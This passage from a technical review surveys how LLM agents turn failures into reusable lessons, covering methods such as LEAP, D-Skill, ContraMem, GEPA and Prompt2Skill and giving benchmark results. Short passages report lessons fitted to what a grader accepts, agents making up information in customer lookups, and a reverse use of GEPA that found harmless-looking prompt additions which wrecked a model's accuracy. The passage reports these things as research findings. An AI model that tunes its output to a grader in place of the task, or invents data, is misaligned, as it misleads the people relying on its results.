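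The left side is the prompt's error rate on new cases, and $\hat R(p)$ is its error rate on the $m$ examples. $P(p)$ is the probability a language model assigns to the prompt's wording, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Short, natural wording has a higher probability, which makes the guarantee tighter.

Madras and colleagues tried this on the task of recognising hate speech in online comments. An automatic search for the most accurate prompt produced a 30-word definition, while a search that also penalised improbable wording produced "Is this hate speech?" The long prompt had a lower error rate on the examples used in the search (8.7% against 13.1%) but a higher one on new comments (14.1% against 11.2%). Lee's argument predicts this pattern, though this is one small task and the difference is modest. The guarantee was also loose, since it only put the short prompt's error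 rate below 47%.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) ran a larger experiment to test whether short text can carry overfitted results. One agent developed machine learning models by trying many variations and checking each on a validation set. Another agent, without access to the validation set, tried to match the result from a summary of at most 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words. It succeeded for 38 of 41 results. The researchers also told agents to raise the validation score at any cost and let them see the validation data. This produced 38 results that were much worse on fresh data than on the validation set, and none could be reproduced from a summary, even one of 128 tokens. Of the 64 results without such a large gap, 58 could be reproduced.

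These experiments support the argument for lessons that have to account for many cases, but the argument is much weaker for a single failure. With $m = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the formula allows the error rate of "Is this hate speech?" to rise by more than 300 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing. Lowering that limit to ten points would take about 1,350 examples.

The argument needs many cases, as the invoice example shows. "Write 03/04/2026 as 2026-04-03" is shorter than any sentence about countries, so a preference for short text would favour the narrowest rule in the table. The country rule would be shorter than a list of individual corrections only after corrections to invoices from many suppliers. A preference for likely text could instead favour "always check formats", which is both short and likely. The guarantee covers that lesson too, but it means only that the lesson will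 help about as little on new invoices as it did on the old ones.

### Early tests of rule-finding

Both explanations assume that a model can find a rule and put it into words. Honovich and colleagues tested this in 2022. They gave models five pairs of inputs and outputs and asked for the instruction that would produce each output from its input, across 24 tasks such as forming plurals, translating words and making sentences more formal. A model then followed each instruction on new inputs, without seeing the original examples.

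Instructions that people wrote scored 66.4 on average. Those from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, scored 43.6, and those from the original GPT-3 scored 6.5. Some of InstructGPT's rules fit the examples but failed because they were too simple. For plurals, it wrote "Add 's' to the end of each word", which works for "cat" but not for "box". Most of the tasks were familiar, so a model could do well by recognising a task it already knew.

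Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, used less familiar puzzles. In ACRE, the model had to work out which objects set off a machine. MiniSCAN asked it to translate commands in an invented language. In List Functions it had to find the operation that changed one list of numbers into another, and in MiniARC the operation that changed one coloured grid into another. GPT-4 proposed five rules at a time, and a program applied each one to the examples. GPT-4 then revised the best rule after seeing where it had failed, for up to three rounds. The table gives the share of puzzles in which every new example came out right:

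| Puzzle | GPT-4 answering directly | Rules applied by a program |
|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 28% | 59% |
| MiniSCAN | 0% | 85% |
| List Functions | 40% | 61% |
| MiniARC | 14% | 15% |

GPT-4 was good at proposing rules on three of the four puzzles but poor at applying them. When it had to apply its own MiniSCAN rules without the program, its score fell from above 80% to almost zero. An agent could likewise write a good lesson and then fail to follow it.

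Qiu and colleagues also noticed that GPT-4 tended to add an exception to a failed rule when it needed a new rule. In one case, its first rule was to remove the number 2 from a list, and after seeing an error it changed the rule to remove 6 if the list contained one and otherwise remove 2. A reflector that worked this way on invoices would keep listing suppliers that put the day first in dates and might never produce a rule about countries.

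### What newer models can do

Models have become much better at using rules, and finding them is now often the harder part. *MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic and tests models on the altered version. Most models did better with the rule and no examples than with 512 examples and no rule. The contrast with GPT-4 in 2023 is partly due to the method, since Qiu's program discarded bad proposals before they counted. Such filtering still helps. *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (Parab, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that a search over rules proposed by a model performed about as well as people, while models that wrote a program directly did notably worse.

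In *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026), agents have to find a rule and then act on it. An agent reads accounts of earlier adventures, which always contain enough information to work out the rule, such as how a guardian's class and role determine the weapon that defeats it. It then has to buy the weapon, travel to the guardian and win. The paper tested six models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash. People beat the strongest model by 13% on a measure of quick success and by 30% on stating the rule, although only seven people took part.

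Acting on a rule also remained harder than knowing the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4-mini scored about 0.10 higher on the weapon tasks and 0.27 higher on the procedure tasks when it only had to name the right weapon or procedure than when it had to carry out the steps. This slightly exaggerates the difference, because the score for carrying out the steps also falls when an agent needs several tries.

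Models' first guesses are often too narrow. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026), a model sees three things that fit a hidden rule and proposes others to test its guess. If the three are all vertebrates and the rule is "animals", a model that guesses "vertebrates" can keep proposing fish and birds, and each will fit. It has to try something outside its guess, such as a beetle, to find out that the rule is wider. Of the 12 models tested, those that more often tried cases outside their current guess generally did better. GPT-5.2-Chat did best, solving 75% of the games. The games were designed to suggest a guess that was too narrow, so they don't show how often models make such guesses elsewhere. But one failed invoice creates much the same situation. A hundred more invoices from the Milan supplier would all fit the rule that only this supplier puts the day first, even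 if other suppliers do too.

Models can also struggle to put a rule into words. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, gave four older open models 100 or 200 labelled examples that left only one possible rule. The models often labelled new examples correctly, but when stating the rule they added irrelevant conditions or made the relevant ones too loose. This matters for stored lessons because the next attempt receives only what the reflector wrote. Rewriting a rule doesn't necessarily improve it. On puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) found that Self-Refine made results much worse, often worse than those from a plain prompt. One explanation it offers is that each rewrite loses more of the rule's detail, so a lesson can also be too short.

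These tests probably understate what the best models can do, because stronger models have come out since. They also give the models several examples, or let them ask for more, so none of the tests directly measures generalisation from one failure.

### Recalled advice

A simpler explanation for a good lesson about dates is that the model is repeating common advice. It might produce "Watch out for day and month order" after any failure that involves a date, and the details of the failure would hardly matter. For familiar rules, this explanation is hard to distinguish from the Bayesian account, because both rely on what the model learned in training and both predict a sensible lesson.

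The two explanations make different predictions about strange rules. Suppose a supplier puts the day first and numbers its months from the start of its financial year, so that April is month 1. It writes 3 April 2026 as "03/01/2026". If the reflector only recalls advice, it will keep recommending care with day and month order, no matter how many of these invoices the agent gets wrong. If it weighs rules against a prior, it will start with the same advice but switch to the supplier's rule as failures accumulate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the strange rule starts out 10,000 times less likely than the usual one, and each invoice fits it 95 times better. After two failures the two rules are about equally likely, and after three the strange one is about 86 times more likely.

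Several experiments with unfamiliar rules suggest that recall isn't the whole explanation. In *MatheMagic*, the model Qwen2.5 14B saw 64 examples and then answered questions on which ordinary arithmetic gives the wrong result. It used ordinary arithmetic 14.5% of the time when the examples followed a consistent altered rule, and 44.5% when they were incoherent. The model responded to the altered rule, even though models in these tests often failed to identify it.

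Zheng and colleagues replaced meaningful names with invented ones such as "krev_A", which should make familiar advice harder to recall. GPT-5.4-mini did about equally well with both kinds of name, and Qwen3.5-27B did slightly better with the invented names on the weapon tasks. On most tasks, success also rose as the examples came closer to determining the rule, then levelled off when the agents received twice as many examples as they needed, as one would expect if they were working out the rule. There were exceptions, and on one task the agents seem to have succeeded mostly by copying weapons from the examples.

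Familiarity also mattered in a 2023 test, where GPT-4 did worse on MiniSCAN when the outputs were invented words instead of English ones. Qiu and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't rule out recall without inspecting the training data. The drop is also consistent with the Bayesian account, which predicts that unfamiliar rules will be harder to find.

It is well established that one failure is consistent with many rules and that models can infer some unfamiliar rules from several examples. That a large model draws a general lesson from one failure by weighing possible rules against a prior is still a conjecture. The experiment with keys and hammers makes this plausible, but its models were tiny and wrote no lessons. For most everyday failures, where good advice is plentiful, models may simply recall that advice, even if they can do more than recall when they have to. A more direct test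 is to keep the topic of a failure but falsify its details, as some experiments do by giving the reflector wrong answers. If the failure only reminds the model of advice it already knows, the resulting lessons should help as much as lessons drawn from the true details.

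## Comparing attempts with a reference and writing the lesson

Designers choose what a reflector reads and what it has to write, though they can't easily change what it learned in training. *D-SKILL* (Yuan, Li and Gonzalez, 2026) kept only the first 10,000 and last 35,000 characters of each attempt's record, because these records can be very long. *CONTRAMEM* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaced details such as names and email addresses with placeholders before the reflector read the record. If a supplier's name is hidden, the reflector can't base a rule on it, but it also can't identify that supplier as the cause of a failure when it is.

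### From a correction to a rule

A reflector asked only what went wrong could give the correct date for the Milan invoice and stop there. Recent systems add requirements that lead it to write a more general lesson. The lessons below are invented to show the effect of each requirement.

| Demand | What the reflector might write |
|---|---|
| Say what was wrong | The entry should be 2026-04-03 |
| Name the decision that caused the failure | The agent took the 3 for the month before converting the date |
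| Leave out names and answers | Don't assume that the first number is the month |
| Say when the rule applies | If both numbers are 12 or less, use the supplier's country or another date on the page to work out the order |
| Say when it doesn't apply | Skip this if the invoice writes the month as a word |

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *NLPG*, asked their reflector to identify the decision that contributed to the failure and told it not to copy answers, names or dates into the lesson. Deng and colleagues asked for a rule exactly one level more general than the case. They also ruled out slogans such as "be careful" unless the lesson said when to act and what to do. Together, these two requirements would exclude "write 03/04/2026 as 2026-04-03" and "always check formats".

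Yuan and colleagues limited the reflector to three lessons per comparison, and each had to include a check the agent could make while working. In one resulting skill file, for chess puzzles, every rule for skipping analysis has to specify what makes the shortcut safe and when the agent must not take it.

All three systems also require evidence from the record. For the Milan invoice, the reflector would have to cite the note where the agent wrote "March 4". This makes it harder to invent a cause, as happened in the old Reflexion logs with the tomato and microwave. But a reflector can still quote a real step and wrongly blame it for the failure.

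None of these studies removed the demands one at a time, so we don't know which of them matter. A strong model may not need them all. In *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers*, Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent one short paragraph of instructions that let it choose its own method, and it still produced rules that helped on new tasks.

### LEAP and its deliberate mistakes

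An early and simple version of the writing step is LEAP, short for Learning Principles, which Zhang, Madaan and colleagues introduced in *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes* (2024). It starts from a few solved examples, usually three, which ordinary few-shot prompting would simply put in the prompt with a new question. LEAP first has the model answer each example 15 times without seeing the solution, and keeps the wrong answers.

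For each wrong answer, the model reads its own reasoning beside the correct reasoning, explains the mistake and writes a principle. The request is "not focused on this one data point, but rather on the general principle". In a second version of the method, the model then condenses the principles into about five. The prompt for every later question includes the principles and the original examples. Writing the principles takes about 34 calls to the model.

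In one example, the model answered that the logarithm of 9 to base 1/3 was 2, when it is −2. It then wrote a principle about calculating powers of the base accurately and remembering what a logarithm is. On a new question, the logarithm of 125√5 to base √5, few-shot prompting gave 7/2 and LEAP gave the correct answer, 7. The lesson, though standard textbook advice, carried over to a different problem.

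Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on DROP (reading comprehension that often needs arithmetic), HotpotQA, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems):

| Test | Solved examples only | One principle per mistake | Condensed principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 72.05% | 79.55% | 78.60% |
| HotpotQA | 36.35% | 39.30% | 39.65% |
| GSM8K | 93.6% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| MATH | 63.5% | 64.5% | 64.0% |

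Because the questions were new, this is evidence of transfer, which the original Reflexion results were not. But the gain was large only on DROP, and it almost disappeared with the newer GPT-4-turbo. That model's score rose from 83.4% to 83.6% with one principle per mistake and fell to 80.0% with condensed principles. On selected tasks from Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, at least one of the two versions of LEAP beat few-shot prompting in 37 of 42 combinations of task and model. Both versions won in 24 combinations, which is better evidence because counting only the better version gives LEAP an extra chance to win by luck.

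Good principles didn't help every model. When Llama-2-chat-70B received principles written by GPT-4, its GSM8K score fell from 52.5% to 51.0% or 49.8%, depending on the version. Zhang and colleagues found that open models of the time could write useful principles but didn't follow them.

### A stronger agent as the reference

LEAP needs correct answers, while D-Skill uses the record of a stronger agent's attempt at the same task. The reflector is not told whether either agent succeeded. It describes how the stronger agent worked differently and turns the most important differences into instructions. In a separate step, a model merges these instructions into a skill file for the weaker agent.

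Yuan and colleagues tried this on SpreadsheetBench-Verified, a set of spreadsheet-editing tasks, drawing lessons from 99 tasks and testing them on 200 others. With the skill file, the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rose from 28.0% to 71.7%, while the stronger agent scored 79.3%. Across spreadsheets, ALFWorld and chess puzzles, the skill files closed between 75% and 95% of the gap between the two agents. To find out whether the comparison itself mattered, the researchers also gave the reflector only one side of it:

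| Records the reflector read | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None (no skill file) | 28.0% | 25.3% |
| Weaker agent only | 47.7% | 49.8% |
| Stronger agent only | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| Both | 71.7% | 73.3% |

This is good evidence for comparing the two agents' records. The reflector has to work out a better approach on its own if it sees only the weaker agent's record, and it can't identify what the weaker agent already does well if it sees only the stronger agent's.

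The size of the improvement is harder to interpret. On spreadsheets and ALFWorld, the stronger agent followed its own skill file, which the reflector never saw. Part of the gap between the agents therefore came from written instructions, and another set of written instructions should be well suited to closing it. The gains on chess puzzles were smaller, at 11 and 14 points.

The method also depends on a capable reflector. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 24.8% of the chess puzzles without a file and 39.0% when Claude Sonnet 5 read the records and wrote the file. When Qwen read the records itself, it solved at most 32.6%. When Qwen did only the merging, it solved 34.3%.

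### Several models on one task

ContraMem compares three models' attempts at the same task, each labeled a success or failure. Its main output is a set of short cards, each with a rule and the situation in which it applies. In one shopping task, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro guessed which variant of a product the user wanted and failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the clear part of the task and asked about the rest. The resulting card contains a rule to do the same, which GPT-5.5 later used successfully on a new task.

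Deng and colleagues tested the cards on 200 held-out tasks involving apps such as email and calendars. Average success for the three models rose from 26.2% to 55.3%. Some of this rise may have come from other features of the system, which also gave fixed advice, such as how to word a question to the user, and interrupted some commands so that the agent could check them.

A better comparison is with cards that the same system made from each model's own attempts, which brought average success to 47.2%. So most of the improvement didn't require other models. Deng and colleagues also checked whether the rest came from having three attempts per task. On 120 of the tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 70.0% of the time with cards from three of its own runs and 77.5% with cards from three different models, a difference of nine tasks. They attribute this to repeated runs of one model sharing its blind spots,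 which is plausible, but nine tasks is modest support.

### Finding the module at fault

Many agents have several modules. A question-answering system might have one module that summarises search results, one that writes a second search query and one that answers. If the answer is wrong, any of them could have caused the error, and an instruction to the whole system may change modules that were working well.

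NLPG (natural-language policy gradients) takes the record of such a system and an evaluation of its final answer, and produces instructions for particular modules. The reflector starts at the last module and works backwards. NLPG borrows this idea from TextGrad, which uses written criticism in place of gradients. At each module, the reflector reads the input, the output and any criticism passed back from later modules. It then writes a correction for that module, passes criticism further back, or stops.

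In an example Liu and colleagues chose, the system found the right documents about two guitarists but gave their shared occupation as "musician". An instruction to choose the most specific shared occupation corrected the answer. The researchers gave the instruction to three modules at once, so even this example doesn't show which module needed it.

On held-out tasks from three benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 59.0 with NLPG, 51.1 with the prompt optimiser GEPA and 38.2 with neither. It is less certain how much finding the right module contributes, because removing that step lowered the score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, by 3.3 points, or five examples out of 150.

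A correct diagnosis also didn't guarantee that the model would fix its response. Liu and colleagues checked 98 diagnoses on IFBench and found that about 78% referred to a requirement the response had broken. Yet when Qwen3-8B received the diagnoses and tried again, it fixed only 8 of 91 failed responses. It had particular trouble with requirements that applied to every word or sentence.

### Why several failures help

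A failed attempt has many features that have nothing to do with the cause. The Milan invoice might also be a scan, run to two pages and include a discount. Suppose there are 20 such irrelevant features, and each appears independently on half of all invoices. About ten will be present in any one failure, and a reflector could blame any of them. The expected number present in all of $n$ failures is

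$$20 \times 0.5^n,$$

which is 2.5 for three failures and about 0.6 for five. If the reflector also reads five successful attempts and discards every feature that appears in any of them, the expected number falls to about 0.02.

Real failures often share irrelevant features, such as one supplier's logo and layout, so the number falls more slowly.

Liu and colleagues use repetition to rank corrections. For failed runs, their score is essentially

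$$w = \frac{n}{N}\,\kappa,$$

where $n$ is the number of separate runs that led to the correction, $N$ is the number of evaluated runs involving that module, and $\kappa$ is the reflector's confidence. If the module had handled 40 invoices and the confidence was 0.9, a correction that came from six failures would score 0.135 and one that came from a single failure 0.0225. The system has room for only a few instructions per module, so the second would probably drop out.

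*SAMULE* (Ge, Romeo and colleagues, 2025) tested a more elaborate way of combining failures on TravelPlanner, in which an agent plans a trip within a budget and other constraints. The reflector first compares each failed attempt with a valid plan. It then reads several attempts at the same trip and lists the types of error, such as breaking a hotel's minimum stay. Finally, it collects examples of each error from different trips and writes advice on avoiding it. Ge and colleagues trained a small model on the combined results to critique new attempts without seeing a valid plan.

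| Reflection | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.44% | 9.44% |
| On the agent's own failed attempt (Reflexion) | 5.56% | 16.67% |
| Fixed advice from failures across tasks | 9.44% | 18.89% |
| Trained reflector | 20.00% | 29.44% |

Advice from many tasks beat reflection on one attempt with both models, but by only about two points with the newer one. The trained reflector did much better, probably because it could pick out the errors in the current attempt, while the fixed advice also covered errors that the agent hadn't made. Agents had up to four tries at each trip, so these scores show that lessons from other tasks can help agents fix failed attempts, but not how often an agent would get a new trip right the first time.

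Ge and colleagues also found that showing the reference more often could hurt performance. The trained reflector reached 18.33% when training used no valid plans, 20.00% when it used them only to analyse single attempts, and 15.56% when it also used them to build the list of errors. A trip can have many valid plans, so choosing a different restaurant from the reference isn't necessarily a mistake. The differences amount to only a few trips, but this explanation makes sense for any task with more than one good answer.

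### Counting before reading

A reflector with enough recorded attempts can count errors across them as well as read them. The coding agent in Singh and colleagues' study received a folder of recorded attempts and wrote programs to analyse them. In 24 recorded sessions, it typically calculated figures such as pass rates and tool use over all the attempts, read the attempts that stood out, and then calculated more figures.

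It found, for example, that agents had made up information for a customer lookup in 16 of 50 attempts, and that 123 of 284 calls to one tool were exact duplicates. Reading a small batch would probably reveal the first problem, contrary to what Singh and colleagues argue, because an error that common has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a batch of eight. But the batch wouldn't show how common the error is, and therefore whether it deserves a rule.

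The example of a missing step is more convincing. In one test, a phone customer had no service because of both a device fault and a billing problem, and the agent had to fix both. None of the 50 recorded attempts included a payment. The coding agent noticed this and wrote a rule about billing, while two prompt optimisers that worked from the same records did not. Comparing a single attempt with a reference that listed the correct steps would probably have revealed the omission, so counting across attempts is most useful when no such reference exists.

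Across four benchmarks, the coding agent's skill files improved held-out accuracy by 16.6 points on average. GEPA gained 10.9 points and SkillOpt, which keeps an edit only if it raises a validation score, gained 5.3. Each skill file cost about $1.60 to produce. When Singh and colleagues gave the other two methods extra validation data on three of the benchmarks, at least one of the two beat the coding agent on each benchmark. They didn't test the coding agent on a small batch of attempts, so its advantage may come partly from being a capable agent that can run code.

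### Typical faults in a written lesson

A lesson can be based on the wrong cause of a failure. One TravelPlanner agent planned a trip that cost $2,064 on a budget of $1,900 and booked a single night in a room with a two-night minimum. The reflector that Ge and colleagues trained identified both problems. Another reflector, trained with a variant of an earlier method called Retroformer, wrote about restaurant locations and meal times, which had nothing to do with the failure. An agent that followed this advice could use its next try to change parts of the plan that were already fine.

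Lessons can also be too narrow. Gemini Pro's score on HotpotQA fell from 28.25% to 23.70% when it used LEAP's principles, one for each mistake. Zhang and colleagues thought the principles were correct but wordy, repetitive and too closely tied to the examples that produced them. Condensing them raised the score only to 25.50%.

Lessons that are too broad can distract agents from what matters. ExpeL, an earlier method that relies on successful attempts, produced advice for TravelPlanner that was mostly about costs and left out hotel rules and travel times. With this advice, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed every trip. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 17.22% with ExpeL, compared with 9.44% without reflection, so general advice isn't always harmful. In ContraMem, the cards turned 232 failures into successes and 23 successes into failures. Deng and colleagues traced the new failures mainly to cards that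 made agents ask for clarification or hesitate when the right action was already clear.

A rule can also be too broad without held-out tasks from the same benchmark revealing it. One of the spreadsheet files from D-Skill includes a rule that the agent should always enter calculated values and never formulas, because the benchmark's grader expects values. This would be bad advice at a company that wants its totals to update when the figures change.

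Finally, a new lesson can contradict an old one. The Milan invoice could produce the lesson "the first number is the day", and the Texas invoice could produce "the first number is the month". An agent that received both would have no basis for choosing between them. ContraMem has a separate editing step, the Curator, in which a model compares each new lesson with similar stored ones and can add it, merge it, narrow it or leave it out. On 160 held-out tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.9% of the time with the Curator's 205 cards and 65.0% of the time with all 273 original cards. The difference doesn't show how much harm contradictions did, because the Curator also removed duplicates and weak lessons.

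The Curator must not add a rule that its material doesn't support. It could limit each of the two invoice lessons to its country only if the lessons mentioned Italy and the United States. The reflector therefore has to record the country, as well as the order of the numbers, when it writes each lesson.

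## Testing lessons before keeping them

A lesson can be wrong even if it names the country, cites a real step and specifies when it applies, because the reflector may have misjudged what caused the failure. Most successful systems therefore have the actor test a lesson before they rely on it. They differ mainly in which tasks they use for the test.

### Retrying the original mistake

The simplest test is to give the actor the failed task again. *Failures Pave the Way* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2023) does this with GPT-3.5 and a stream of questions. When the model gets a question wrong, it is given the correct answer, explains it, and rewrites the explanation as "if …, then …" rules. It then answers the question again with each rule in its prompt and keeps only the rules that lead to the correct answer. If no rule does, the model looks up similar mistakes it also failed to fix, writes new rules from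 the whole group, and tests them the same way.

This test checks only whether a lesson fixes the original failure, so even a lesson that covers a single date, such as "write 03/04/2026 as 2026-04-03", would pass. The test can also reject lessons that would have helped with later tasks.

The surviving rules helped with later questions. On BBQ-Lite, a set of multiple-choice questions about social bias, accuracy was 75.4% without rules and 91.6% with them, compared with 85.3% when the model was asked to reason step by step. One rule was not to assume that a person is poor or wealthy without information about their finances. But BBQ-Lite's questions come from templates, so even a fairly narrow rule can apply to many of them. On three text classification tasks, the rules added between 0.4 and 2 points.

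### GEPA, step by step

In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe a prompt optimiser that adds a test on other tasks. The name is short for Genetic-Pareto. GEPA improves a system with one or more modules, each with its own prompt, and begins with a pool that contains only the original system. It uses one set of tasks to find failures (the feedback set) and another to compare prompts (the validation set). It then repeats these steps until it has used up its budget of attempts:

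1. Choose a version of the system from the pool, and one module to change. The modules take turns.
2. Run that version on three tasks from the feedback set. Record the steps, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages from a compiler.
3. Have the reflector read these records with the module's current prompt and write a new prompt.
4. Run the changed system on the same three tasks, and discard the change if the average score hasn't improved.
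5. Otherwise, add the changed system to the pool and score it on the whole validation set.

At the end, GEPA returns the version with the highest average score on the validation set.

Step 4 is another repair test. It takes little compute and removes changes that don't even help with the failures that prompted them. Step 5 uses tasks that the reflector hasn't read about, so a rule for a single invoice would hardly improve the results.

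In the experiments, GEPA expanded a one-line prompt for the second search in a system that answers HotpotQA questions into most of a page. The original only asked for a search query. The new prompt instructs the model to look for linked documents that the first search missed, instead of rephrasing the question. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. The prompt also includes a sample query about the Madeira archipelago. GEPA's instructions to its reflector call for "niche and domain specific" facts, whereas NLPG's exclude names and answers. Validation makes such detail less risky, because a prompt that is too specific should score poorly on other tasks.

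### The Pareto set

The choice in step 1 determines which lessons later changes build on. If the search always chooses the version with the best average, it can use its whole budget refining one strategy. GEPA instead compares versions on each validation task separately. Suppose it has three prompts for the invoice agent and three validation documents with ten fields each. The table shows, with invented numbers, how many fields the agent gets right with each prompt on each document.

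| Prompt | Milan invoice | Texas invoice | Lyon credit note | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: use the country to read dates | 9 | 9 | 4 | 7.3 |
| B: enter credit notes as negative amounts | 5 | 6 | 8 | 6.3 |
| C: check every field twice | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |

Prompt A is best on the Milan and Texas invoices, and B is best on the Lyon credit note, so these two prompts form the Pareto set. GEPA picks one of them at random to build on, with odds proportional to the number of tasks each one leads on, so it picks A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. It doesn't build on C, although C has a higher average than B. B is worth keeping because it contains a lesson that A lacks, and a later change could add the rule about dates to B. If several prompts tie for first place on a task, GEPA also removes any prompt if another one does at least as well on every task and better on at least one.

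An optional step called Merge combines two versions that changed different modules, keeping the improved prompt for each module. It raised the average score with GPT-4.1 mini from 65.2 to 66.4 but lowered it with Qwen3-8B from 54.9 to 52.4.

### The comparison with GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with the reinforcement learning method GRPO on six benchmarks, using Qwen3-8B. In HoVer, a system has to find the Wikipedia documents needed to check a claim. In PUPA, a trusted model has to get help from an untrusted one without revealing private information. AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math contain math problems. GRPO training used 24,000 attempts on each benchmark.

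| Benchmark | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

According to the 2025 abstract, GEPA outperforms GRPO by 6% on average and by up to 20%, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. The abstract of the version presented at the ICLR conference, *GEPA* (Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), gives these figures in percentage points and lowers the maximum to 19. The factor of 35 comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts. Over its full runs, GEPA made between 3 and 13 times fewer attempts than GRPO.

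These results are good evidence that rewriting prompts can achieve more than GRPO when the number of attempts is limited. They don't show what GRPO could achieve with more attempts, and some studies have given it hundreds of thousands. Most of GEPA's average lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, where its written feedback listed relevant documents that the system had not yet found, while GRPO received only a score. GRPO did better on AIME-2025, but its 6-point lead amounts to nine answers out of 150.

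The comparison with other prompt optimisers is closer to like for like, since all of them used GPT-4.1 mini and similar numbers of attempts. The average score rose from 53.0 to 65.2 with GEPA, 59.1 with TextGrad, and 58.7 with MIPROv2, which searches for a good combination of instructions and worked examples. GEPA's prompts also carried over from one model to another. Those it developed with Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average to 62.0, more than TextGrad or MIPROv2 achieved by working with GPT-4.1 mini directly.

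### The cost of testing and the value of search

Attempt counts leave out calls to the reflector, but GEPA made only 17 to 92 of these per run. All its runs with GPT-4.1 mini cost $86 in total. Testing lessons used far more of the budget than writing them. On HotpotQA, running three tasks before and after a change takes six attempts, and if the new version survives, scoring it on the validation set takes another 300. GEPA reached its best prompts after 79 to 737 attempts on the feedback set, excluding validation attempts.

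Some of this validation may be unnecessary. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) tested variants of GEPA that ran 20 full validations instead of 30, and at least one variant led in seven of ten combinations of model and dataset. The new approach had more chances to lead because it had several variants, so the result is stronger evidence that fewer validations can be enough than that they improve performance.

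To measure the effect of the Pareto set, Agrawal and colleagues changed only how GEPA chose which version of the prompts to build on. Across four benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 48.8 with the original prompts and 61.3 with GEPA, but only 54.9 when GEPA always built on the version with the best average and 54.0 when it chose from the top four. About half of the 12.5-point gain therefore depended on the search strategy. The other half isn't necessarily due to what the reflector learned from failures, because the simpler strategies also tried many prompts and kept the best.

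### Lucky prompts

Trying many prompts on the same validation set makes the best score look better than it should, because the winner is likely to have been lucky as well as good. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) estimate the size of this effect. If $k$ prompts are no better than the original, the best of them will still appear to gain about

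$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

on $n$ validation tasks. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between a new prompt's score and the original's. With nine prompts, 100 tasks and a standard deviation of 18.1 points, the apparent gain is about 3.8 points. This is a rough guide, since it treats the prompts as independent when in fact they build on each other.

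Giummarra and colleagues ran GEPA and SkillOpt with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash and had Claude Opus 4.8 write the changes. The gains below are in points.

| Method and benchmark | Gain expected from luck | Validation gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 3.8 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 3.4 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 7.9 | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 8.3 | 6.0 | 0.4 |

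Only one validation gain was larger than the estimated effect of luck, and it was also the only one that largely carried over to held-out tasks. But even a large gain may not carry over. With another model, Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on its HotpotQA validation tasks and lost 3.2 on the held-out ones.

A lesson can also pass by teaching the model what the grader accepts. GEPA raised DeepSeek's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 85.2% to 90.8%, but much of this gain seems to have come from rules about the form of the answer, such as giving exact values instead of decimals. Such rules are useful if the real task has the same requirements, but they don't make the model better at mathematics. The starting prompts were also deliberately minimal, and in a pilot with a carefully written one, neither method found an improvement.

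Agrawal and colleagues showed how much a score can depend on wording by running GEPA in reverse, to find harmless-looking additions to a prompt that made a model do worse. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. For the most part, the model seems to have understood the problems as well as before, but it ended its responses by copying the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of giving its answer.

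### Fresh tasks for every comparison

One way to reduce the role of luck is to use new tasks each time. *Prompt2Skill* (Ni, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a skill file from a short description of a task, and finds or generates its own practice tasks. In each round, the reflector reads failures and proposes several edited versions of the file. The actor then runs the current version and each edited one on a fresh batch. If $w$ is the number of tasks that only the new version solves and $l$ the number that only the old version solves, a new version qualifies when $w > l$ and

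$$\frac{|w - l| - 1}{\sqrt{w + l}} \ge 1.$$

Tasks that both versions solve, or both fail, don't count. With nine wins and four losses, the left side is about 1.11, so the new version qualifies. With eight wins and five losses, it is about 0.55, so the system keeps the old version.

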